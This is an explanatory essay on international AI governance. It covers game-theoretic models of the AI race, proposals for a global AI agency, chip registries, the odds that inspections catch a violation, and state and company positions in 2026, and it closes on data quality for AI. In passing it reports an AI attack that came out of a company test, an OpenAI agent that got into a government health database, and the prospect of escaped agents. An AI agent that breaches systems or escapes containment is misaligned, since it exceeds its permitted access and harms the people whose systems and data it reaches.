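For example, if each racing state added a 3% chance of disaster, *c* would be $15 billion. A state that raced alone would then lose $5 billion (10 − 15 = −5), whereas it would lose nothing by being careful. But a careful state facing a racer would lose $35 billion, and joining the race would cut its loss to $30 billion. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both states want to be careful, and each would race only if it feared that the other would.

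In a stag hunt, an international body can do a lot just by showing each state what the other is doing. Its job is harder in a prisoner's dilemma, because it has to change the payoffs. With the numbers in the table, a penalty of more than $5 billion would stop a state from racing against a careful rival, but it would take more than $15 billion if the rival is also racing.

A prisoner's dilemma is also easier to solve if the states face it every year, because each can promise to be careful until the other races. In this example the promise works if each state values next year's result at least a third as much as this year's. The promise fails if a state can race in secret, or if one year's lead is enough to win permanently.

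Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In effect, he thinks *c* is larger than *b*. If every government agreed, the race would more or less stop by itself. But each government acts on its own estimate of the danger, and a government that puts *c* at $5 billion will race even if its rival puts *c* at $25 billion. An international body could therefore change what governments do just by helping them agree on the size of the risk.

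### Seven kinds of international body

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. The models differ widely in how much power they give these bodies.

| Model | What the body does | Example outside AI | What an AI version might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes what experts know | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Report on what frontier models can do |
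| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Helps states agree on informal norms | G20 | Get states to promise human oversight of AI research |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Brings national rules into line | International Civil Aviation Organization | Write common safety tests |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Inspects, restricts or bans | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspect large data centres |
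| Stabilisation and emergency response | Helps states handle a crisis | World Health Organization, during an outbreak | Warn governments about an escaped agent |
| International joint research | Pools money and scientists | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Run a shared safety laboratory |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Shares a technology more widely | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Give poorer countries access to chips and models |

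"An agency for AI" can mean any of these. The law scholar Simon Chesterman once proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would enforce red lines against weaponised or uncontainable AI. In return, countries such as the United States and China would share some of their technology, as Cosmos' *Redlining the robots* describes. His 2026 agency has the same name but no red lines. Project Syndicate's *AI Needs UN Oversight* calls for a UN agency to help decide which AI products may go on sale. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further and would ban research that leads towards superintelligence, though its drafters admit that the political will doesn't exist yet. A government could support the proposal in the first row of the table and oppose this treaty without contradicting itself.

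The review also describes a proposal by Trager and colleagues to deter developers from moving abroad to escape regulation. An international organisation would certify countries instead of companies. Certified countries would put up trade barriers against uncertified ones, and against products that contain AI from them. A developer that moved to a country with lax rules would then lose most of its customers. Each country would inspect its own companies, so developers wouldn't have to show trade secrets to foreign inspectors.

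Weaker kinds of international bodies also have problems. A forum open to every country may agree only on what its least willing member will accept. A scientific panel on AI has less data to work with than climate scientists do, because companies hold much of it. The IPCC also came after almost two decades of international scientific assessments, and AI researchers have had nothing comparable.

The world may end up with several overlapping institutions instead of a single agency, as Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts. The UN already has its scientific panel and Global Dialogue. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI*. In September, the US treasury secretary and China's vice premier discussed warning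 each other about AI incidents that threaten national security (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

With this division of labour, a company may tell a scientific panel things that it would hide from an inspector, but there may be no one with the job of stopping a dangerous project. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, finds that most international institutions lack the means to constrain states and AI companies, and that none has made substantial progress on governing AI worldwide.

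### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, explains how several of the models could fit together. His plan relies on controlling computing power. Frontier training needs enormous data centres, and many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He thinks that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's did, and as much electricity as a city of a million people.

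Belfield starts with domestic regulation. Developers would have to tell their government before any training run above about 10²⁶ operations. As models became more dangerous, developers would have to make a documented case that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually get approval for it. They would also have to protect their weights from theft. When Belfield wrote, no developer met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

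To catch secret training runs, an auditor could send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The test shows whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. After training, the government would have the model tested and could refuse to let the developer release it.

An international AI agency would then make these national systems consistent. Like the IAEA, it would write standards, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from the technology. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, whose members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore. If the institutes agree on the best way to test a model for hacking ability, and each country puts that method into its own rules, it becomes an international standard. Governments would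 settle broader questions, such as how much risk to accept, at the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and have included China.

Staff would start with light monitoring, checking that companies had published the safety policies they promised. They would then try remote checks on chips, and later inspect data centres in countries that allowed it. Critics say that AI can't be inspected like uranium because it is intangible software. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model, but that training one takes buildings, chips and electricity.

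The agency's power would come from his third institution, a secure chips agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. Every chip would have a unique identity and an entry in a registry, and auditors would randomly check who held it. Later chips might have built-in monitoring features.

Losing access to chips is a penalty that could end a prisoner's dilemma. It would be severe for a country that depends on imported chips but much less so for a country that makes its own, and China is spending heavily to do that.

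The last institution Belfield proposes is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models together. The members would agree on a pilot project, run it, raise the funding if it went well and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. They would seek agreements with adversaries only after that. He argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or state.

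The partnership would end the race between the companies that joined it, but it could easily make the race between states worse, because China would see its main rivals combining their money and chips. Leaving the agreement with adversaries until last is therefore risky. The certification and chip agreements carry less of this risk, since China could qualify for both. A government could also support them without wanting the partnership.

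Belfield acknowledges that the institutions would have much less to control if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power that frontier models need, or if developers could spread a training run across many small sites. He also thinks that building the institutions may take years or decades, which is a long time given that the leading companies think they may soon automate AI research.

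### Two proposals from scholars

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Anka Reuel made the best-known early call for a worldwide agency in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* (2023). They wanted a "global, neutral, non-profit" body with support from governments, large technology companies, non-profits, universities and the wider public. They argued that a patchwork of national rules full of loopholes protects nobody, and that companies shouldn't want to build a different model for each country.

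Their agency would bring experts together and develop technical tools, such as software that measures how much misinformation is online and how much of it comes from AI. They didn't give it the power to order anything. They mentioned the IAEA, which has inspection rights, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which advises countries that make their own laws, but left the choice between these models for later. That's reasonable for a short article, but two readers could both support the proposal while one wants an agency that inspects and the other wants one that only advises.

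Reason Foundation opposes the proposal in *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*. The worry has some basis, because Marcus and Reuel suggested that the agency might consider how to penalise the mass spreading of misinformation. Governments disagree bitterly about what counts as misinformation, and some would use the label against their critics. A narrow mandate would limit this danger, as it would for a national agency, and would probably encourage more countries to join.

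*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) is clearer about what its proposed agency would do. Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who both served on the UN's AI advisory body, published the plan in July 2026 as governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue. The agency would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments that lack experts, and give states a place to share information about frontier risks. It would not "license every model", and the plan gives it no authority to issue orders to companies or states.

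A coalition of willing states would found the agency with scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies. Chesterman and Hall suggest countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore. They think the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run but shouldn't be able to delay its founding.

Starting without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, makes sense for training regulators and agreeing on how to report incidents. Most countries can't test a frontier model themselves, and they would gain from such an agency even if those two ignored it. The agency would do little about the AI race, because the main competitors wouldn't be members. Chesterman and Hall also complain that voluntary commitments can't substitute for public authority, yet the agency they describe would have very little authority. It could still prepare standards for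 a stronger body to enforce later.

### What OpenAI has asked for

In 2023 Altman and two other OpenAI founders proposed an international authority for superintelligence that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. OpenAI returned to the subject repeatedly in 2026, and its proposals varied a good deal.

In May Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the company would support a US-led body that included China and might resemble the IAEA. One way to create it would be to link CAISI, the American testing centre, with safety institutes abroad (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026)). In June Altman and Pachocki wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up.

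In early July, Altman gave some detail on membership, proposing a forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others that would set standards, analyse risks and act as a check on the companies. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Withholding access is a real penalty, but Altman didn't settle who would decide that a member had broken the rules. Chesterman and Hall pointed out that he didn't mention the UN.

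The heads of the leading companies also disagree about China. At the G7 summit in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly told leaders that cooperation on chips and access to frontier models should exclude China (PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026)). A coalition without China could stop American companies from undercutting one another on safety, but it couldn't give Washington and Beijing the reassurance about each other's actions that a stag hunt requires.

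OpenAI's proposal of 21 September is the most specific, and it gives the international body the least power. CAISI and national industry groups would develop technical standards with the safety institutes of countries including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya. The standards would cover how to measure AI's role in building its successors, when automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents. OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses" or approval requirements, and that each government would decide whether to adopt them (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). An OpenAI official told Curi that the incident standards should cover tests as well as real-world use, so they would apply to an attack like the one in July.

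The body therefore could not order anyone to do anything, and its standards could become binding only through national law. Less than two weeks earlier, Lehane (2026) had asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He also wanted international agreement on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's plan could achieve quite a lot if Congress and other legislatures made such standards compulsory. Otherwise, a company could ignore them without penalty.

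OpenAI would have to follow these rules, and it has a lot to gain from how governments write them. Complying with a single set of standards would be cheaper than complying with dozens of national ones, and standards without licences would let OpenAI keep deciding when to release its models. It would also benefit from American leadership. The principles behind *OpenAI for Countries*, its programme for foreign governments, include extending its technology lead and building a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" (OpenAI). OpenAI would also gain customers from a forum that supplied American models to countries that followed the rules.

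None of this makes the proposals wrong. A company that wants to be careful but fears losing to a reckless rival has an honest interest in common rules, as the payoff table shows. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* calls the industry's offer "obviously self-serving" but still recommends accepting it if governments make the result enforceable. The companies' response to that condition would be a good test of their sincerity, because an enforceable agreement could one day require OpenAI to delay a model it wanted to sell.

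## Whether a worldwide agency could verify and enforce its rules

An agreement that could make OpenAI delay a model would need someone to check that OpenAI and its foreign rivals were complying. Doubts about a worldwide agency are usually about whether it could detect violations, whether powerful states would consent to it, and whether anyone could trust it with the power it would need. Resolving one of these doubts doesn't help much with the others. For example, even the best monitoring equipment is useless in a country that won't let anyone install it.

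### What nuclear inspectors can and can't do

The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and the agency checks. Each country declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. The sites keep accounts, much as a bank does, and inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

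Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships out 80 kg and ends with 510 kg. The missing material is 500 + 100 − 80 − 510 = 10 kg. The agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so it would want an explanation, though in a large plant small measurement errors can add up to a gap of that size. Inspectors also check the accounts by measuring samples, sealing containers, installing cameras and wiping surfaces for particles of uranium that shouldn't be there.

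These methods work only where inspectors know to look. Before 1991, Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme in undeclared buildings at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The agency now asks countries to accept an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access at short notice, but countries can refuse.

Iran is the agency's best-known case. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a plant to enrich uranium. Inspectors investigated, and the agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how the sanctions led to negotiations and then to a deal in which Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, but the United States withdrew in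 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

By June 2025 inspectors had measured more than 400 kg of uranium in Iran enriched to a level not far below weapons grade. That month the agency's board again declared Iran in breach. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation, and inspectors could no longer see what had happened to the uranium. The agency was good at measuring what Iran had declared, but it needed outside help to find the secret plant and had no control over what governments did with its findings.

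The agency achieved less in Syria. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, but American intelligence didn't tell the agency until the following year that the building had probably housed a reactor. Syria allowed one visit and then refused any more. The agency's board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, but the Council took no action.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has stronger inspection rights on paper. At another member's request, it can launch an inspection within 12 hours of giving notice, but no member made such a request in the treaty's first 25 years. When the organisation suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 for breaking the ban, Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council prevented stricter measures. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and Wasil notes that the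 organisation opened no official investigation.

An AI agency that relied on the Security Council would have an even harder job than the IAEA. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the Council's five permanent members keep their nuclear weapons, so the IAEA mostly inspects countries that have no veto. An AI agency would most need to inspect the United States and China, which can each veto any Council action against them.

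For that reason, the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow may be a better guide. Under New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. No world body enforced the treaty. Each country complied partly because the other could stop if it didn't. The treaty shows that bitter rivals can accept intrusive inspections, but such arrangements can break down. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

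Wasil concludes from the nuclear and chemical cases that compliance comes and goes, and that an AI agreement should therefore aim to give safety researchers more time. A treaty that collapsed after ten years could still be well worth having if researchers made good use of that time.

### What an inspector could count

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy say AI has far more uses than a weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies and other non-state actors do much of the work on it, and experts disagree about its danger. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear methods wouldn't work for AI.

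The accounting formula works because nobody can copy plutonium. If 10 kg leaves a plant, the plant has 10 kg less. But someone can steal a model's weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place, so the accounts would still balance.

| Item | Can an inspector count it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Yes, by weight | Secret sites, and measuring errors in large plants |
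| Advanced chips | Yes, one by one | They are small, easy to smuggle and give off no radiation |
| Large data centres | Yes, partly from satellite images | An ordinary data centre looks much the same from outside |
| Training runs | Only indirectly | A busy chip might be training a model or serving customers |
| Model weights | No | Anyone with access can copy them |
| Algorithms | No | They spread through papers, software and people who change jobs |

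The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Algorithms are even harder to contain. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak to rivals even under security as tight as that of wartime Los Alamos.

An agency would therefore do best to count chips, as Haydn Belfield's plan for a chip registry would. How accurate the count must be depends on how many chips a dangerous project needs. Suppose that a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100, and that a training run uses 40% of this capacity. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several American bills, would take 10,000 chips

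10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or a little under ten months. With 1,000 chips it would take almost eight years. Losing track of 1,000 chips would therefore be tolerable under this threshold. Losing track of 10,000 would not, and that is only 1% of a stock of a million. Newer chips and better algorithms reduce the number that a violator needs, so the count would have to become more accurate every year.

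Counting chips also doesn't show what they are being used for. An inspector could ask a developer to save copies of a model's weights at regular points during training, pick two neighbouring copies at random, and repeat the training between them. If the result matched the later copy, the developer probably trained the model in the way it declared. The inspector would need a trusted computer for this, and the developer would have to expose some of its most valuable secrets to that computer. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the two results might not match exactly even if the developer was honest.

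Counting chips would not have caught the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which came out of an ordinary test by a known company. An inspector would have found the right number of chips. Enforcing a rule about how companies seal their test environments requires something closer to a safety inspection, with access to staff and records. An agency would need both kinds of inspection to prevent both secret training runs and careless testing.

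### The odds of catching a violation

Suppose that an agency inspects 20% of declared data centres at random each quarter, and that any visit to a site where a violation is under way would reveal it. A site escapes inspection in a given quarter with probability 0.8. The chance of detecting a violation that lasts three quarters is then

1 − 0.8³ = 1 − 0.512 ≈ 49%.

If the violation lasts one quarter, the chance of detection falls to 20%. If a visit reveals a violation only half the time, because the violator hides it well, the chance over three quarters is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. To reach 95% over three quarters, with visits that always reveal a violation, the agency would have to inspect about 63% of sites each quarter.

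Few data centres are large enough for frontier training. An agency could station inspectors permanently at the largest, as the IAEA does at some of the biggest nuclear plants, and visit the others at random. Staff numbers are probably not the main obstacle to monitoring declared sites.

The agency cannot find a violation at an undeclared site by inspecting declared ones, however many it visits. It would have to rely on other evidence, such as satellite images, electricity use, chip sales and informants. A secret site with hundreds of thousands of chips would need so much power and cooling that foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice it, but one with 10,000 chips would be much easier to disguise as an ordinary business data centre. People who knew about Iran's secret plant revealed it, so protecting whistleblowers abroad might help detection as much as better equipment would.

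An agency that can't detect every violation also needs a larger penalty. In the invented race between two states, a guaranteed penalty of more than $5 billion was enough to stop one state from racing against a careful rival. If the agency has only a 49% chance of catching the racing state, the penalty must be more than about $10.2 billion, because 0.49 × $10.2 billion ≈ $5 billion. If the rival is also racing, the penalty must be more than about $31 billion.

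A world body would struggle to collect a fine of that size from a superpower. It could threaten to cut off advanced chips, as Belfield suggests, but the threat works only on a country that would otherwise receive them, and the United States already denies China its best chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own. An agency could instead offer better chips as a reward for accepting inspections, if Washington were willing. But as China makes more of its own chips, the offer weakens and inspectors would have more chips to count, at factories they have never seen.

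Some strategists would do without an agency. Hatz describes a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power threatens to attack its rivals' AI infrastructure to deter them from seeking dominance through superintelligence. This needs no treaty or inspectors' report, but states would still have to find out what their rivals were doing, and they might attack by mistake. An agency that could show that a suspicious data centre was harmless would be useful even to governments that preferred to rely on threats.

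### What the major powers will accept

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly, whereas only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

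France, which called the meeting, wanted countries to write rules together within the UN and set up a worldwide mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary said that people would get AI's largest benefits only if it was regulated. Russia wanted each country to decide its own controls and talks among governments to proceed by consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). A year earlier, Council members had been divided in much the same way over whether to centralise governance or leave it to national frameworks (CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*).

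The United States was the clearest opponent. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was settled policy, and in June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had urged governments to treat AI as an opportunity and pursue "innovation sovereignty", by which he meant the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

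The American companies asked for more than their government would accept. Stanciuc reported that Altman wanted common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building systems that let states assess frontier models (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since they called for slowing frontier AI development.

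China called for shared governance and already had its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed in 2025. It's hard to know how serious this support is, because China risks little by endorsing global governance while Washington is certain to block it. Letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be a major concession. Washington also has an obvious reason to distrust an organisation that its main rival created.

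The same problem defeated the first attempt to control nuclear technology. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals can't be expected to find such a plan fair. OpenAI's proposals could face the same objection because they usually put the United States in charge.

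The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years after the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only when both superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers similarly agree on what stability would look like. If an AI agreement takes as long, it will come far too late, though a serious accident could speed it up.

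Meanwhile, the US and China have made smaller deals. At a summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Before the November meeting, Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the meeting, in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Yet Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that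 Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

These deals are worth having. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack by the other. Sharing test methods will be harder. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz also reviews, found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust because each side risks revealing sensitive information. For example, a good test of a model's hacking ability reveals something about the tester's knowledge of hacking.

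But the rules that rivals find easiest to accept are often the hardest to check. No outside inspector can tell whether an officer really considered an AI system's recommendation before approving a strike. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-designed biological weapons would also be hard to check. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which has no inspectorate, and then ran an enormous secret programme. Chips are much easier to count, but the United States and China are competing over them.

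The UN's own bodies avoid this difficulty because their roles are more limited. The Scientific Panel gives every country the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue gives every country a say. As the General Assembly opened in September, the panel published an account of the July attack on Hugging Face, which is useful to governments that can't investigate such attacks themselves. On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further, asking the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a framework with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has inspectors, so member states would have to create that oversight from scratch.

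On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

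The compact's human oversight provision is the most likely to be agreed, since Trump and Xi have already accepted something similar for military decisions. Independent checks are more important but much less likely. The G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors, so a single government could reduce the checks to a promise. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, but Britain would have a stronger case for independent checks abroad if its AI Security Institute had the legal power to require them at home.

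### Whether anyone should trust it

Even people who want strict rules might hesitate to give a world body the power to enforce them. Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel proposed a global agency that "society at large" would help guide. In reply, Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, asked who would represent society and who would choose the representatives. Governments and large technology companies already have plenty of influence, so they would probably end up in charge.

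Reason objects mainly on free speech grounds, because Marcus and Reuel suggest penalising misinformation. National governments would impose any penalties, but Reason argues that this would make the agency more useful to a censor, because a president who wanted to silence critics could say that neutral international experts had found them to be spreading falsehoods. Reason also argues that AI has a huge number of scattered users with purposes that nobody can list in advance, so checking on them would require invasive government monitoring of how people use AI.

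The usual reply is that the agency should have a narrow technical mandate. It would count chips, inspect large data centres and test whether models can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. It would not regulate what a chatbot may say about an election. States would be the parties to the agreement, and inspectors would visit a few dozen companies and sites, so ordinary users would hardly notice.

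Reason's own article supports this reply by contrasting the proposed agency with the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose goals it calls more finite, familiar and measurable. The number of chips is measurable in the same way. The free-speech objection is therefore strong against the agency that Marcus and Reuel sketched but fairly weak against one that only monitors computing power.

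Governments can still widen a narrow mandate. Once inspectors have equipment in every large data centre, some governments will ask them to look for extremist propaganda, and then for anything those governments choose to call extremist. Some risks that scientists take seriously, such as AI that manipulates people on a large scale, also raise questions about speech. The founders could write the limits into the treaty and require every member to approve any extension. That would make it harder for the agency to adapt to new dangers, but the protection is probably worth it.

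States have their own reasons to distrust inspectors. In the 1990s American intelligence used a UN weapons inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An AI inspector could do more damage, because a stolen copy of a frontier model's weights might be worth billions of dollars to a rival. Neither Washington nor Beijing will admit inspectors who could steal one. Monitoring equipment that reports only totals, such as how many chips were running and for how long, would reduce the danger, particularly if engineers from both countries had taken it apart to examine it before use.

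## The argument for relying on data-rich AI

Congress has discussed an AI agency for more than three years without creating one, and the US government won't accept a worldwide one. The effort put into regulation might do more good elsewhere. A hospital could use AI to read scans now, and a benefits office could use it to answer questions, if the AI has the right data. People use "the right data" loosely, so the argument needs definitions first.

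### Three ways data enters an AI system

An AI system is data-rich if it has enough good data for a given task. A chatbot trained on most of the public internet may be data-rich for writing cover letters but data-poor for telling a British carer which benefits she can claim this month.

The data can enter through training, through retrieval at the time of use, or through feedback after deployment.

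Majithia and Simperl (2024), in *Methods to Assess the UK Government’s Current Role as a Data Provider*, measured how much government web pages matter to language models by making five small models forget them. They ran training in reverse on 20 pages about welfare, so that each model got worse at predicting those pages but stayed about as good at other text. They then asked 18 questions about British benefits, such as who can claim Universal Credit if they have children. Factual errors rose by 42.6% on average, while grammar and formatting barely got worse. One researcher graded all the answers by hand, and the largest models had only 8 billion weights, so the effect on a frontier model could be quite different. A second experiment found that data.gov.uk, the government's portal for statistics and other datasets, was not an important source for the models, so a government can publish a lot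 of data that models never learn.

In retrieval, a model looks up relevant text before answering. Software cuts documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software finds the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's and gives them to the model. If a benefit rule changes, an official can replace the document the same day without retraining the model. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) tested a related method with the National Archives, connecting models to official legal data through a standard interface. GDS's *Data maturity* (2026) reports early evidence of a significant improvement in the models' outputs.

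Once people are using the system, they give feedback by correcting its answers, and the developer retrains the model or fixes the documents it searches. This can work very well, but feedback misses some mistakes. A bank that uses AI to approve loans learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it turned down would have. If the system wrongly rejects a whole group, more use won't produce the data that would reveal the mistake.

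### What counts as good data

Good data is accurate, relevant to the task, broad enough to cover the people and cases the system will be used for, and lawful to use. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) use a similar definition, which comes from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. They add that the data must be in a form that machines can easily process.

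Old data can fail the accuracy test even if it was right when collected. In *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, Simperl describes a search for crime statistics on data.gov.uk. One important Home Office dataset dated from 2018. Many of the other results came from local authorities, so nobody could combine them into a national picture. The AI agents in her tests gave up on official data and took their statistics from less reliable websites.

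Coverage depends on how detailed the data is as well as how many people it includes. The government's guidelines warn that summary tables, though convenient for reports, leave out the variation that a model needs to learn from. Such tables can therefore be useless for training.

Lawful access can be slow. One government team wanted to use AI to analyse public consultations, but aligning the privacy notices of several departments took more than a year. Companies have often moved faster, and the economist Daron Acemoglu complains in The Signal's *Grappling with the giants* that AI developers harvest purchases, posts, photos and copyrighted work without getting consent from the people who created them or paying them. Such data may be accurate and relevant, but it isn't good data in this sense if the law required permission.

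The four conditions can also conflict. Removing personal details protects privacy but can make a dataset less useful, and letting people opt out reduces coverage, possibly more for some groups than others.

Organisations also have to look after their data. The National Archives' legal data was close to ready for AI largely because the organisation managed it well. Think Digital Partners' *GDS and National Archives pilot highlights importance of data maturity* (2026) quotes the Government Digital Service's conclusion that "good data managed poorly is not AI ready".

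### Why a lot of data may be worth very little

The best-known warning against relying on quantity comes from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of voters supports a candidate. The error in the sample's average is exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where *f* is the share of the population in the sample and σ measures how much people differ. The last term, ρ, is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity the pollster is measuring. If the candidate's supporters are slightly more willing to answer, ρ is slightly above zero. Random sampling keeps it extremely close to zero.

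A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of about σ/√*n*. Setting the two errors equal gives the effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would be just as accurate:

effective sample size ≈ (f/(1 − f)) × (1/ρ²).

From a large survey about the 2016 US election, Meng estimates that ρ was about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. Trump's voters were very slightly under-represented among people who stated a preference. With a ρ of that size, a sample of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, is worth only

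(0.01/0.99) × (1/0.005²) ≈ 404 randomly chosen people.

In a close race, the result would be wrong by about 2.5 percentage points, but a pollster who treated the 2.3 million responses as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.1 points. Meng argues that more data makes us more confident in such wrong results.

The table applies the formula to an electorate of 230 million.

| Share sampled | People in the sample | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.005 | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.05 |
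|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 million | 404 | 4 |
| 10% | 23 million | 4,444 | 44 |
| 50% | 115 million | 40,000 | 400 |
| 90% | 207 million | 360,000 | 3,600 |

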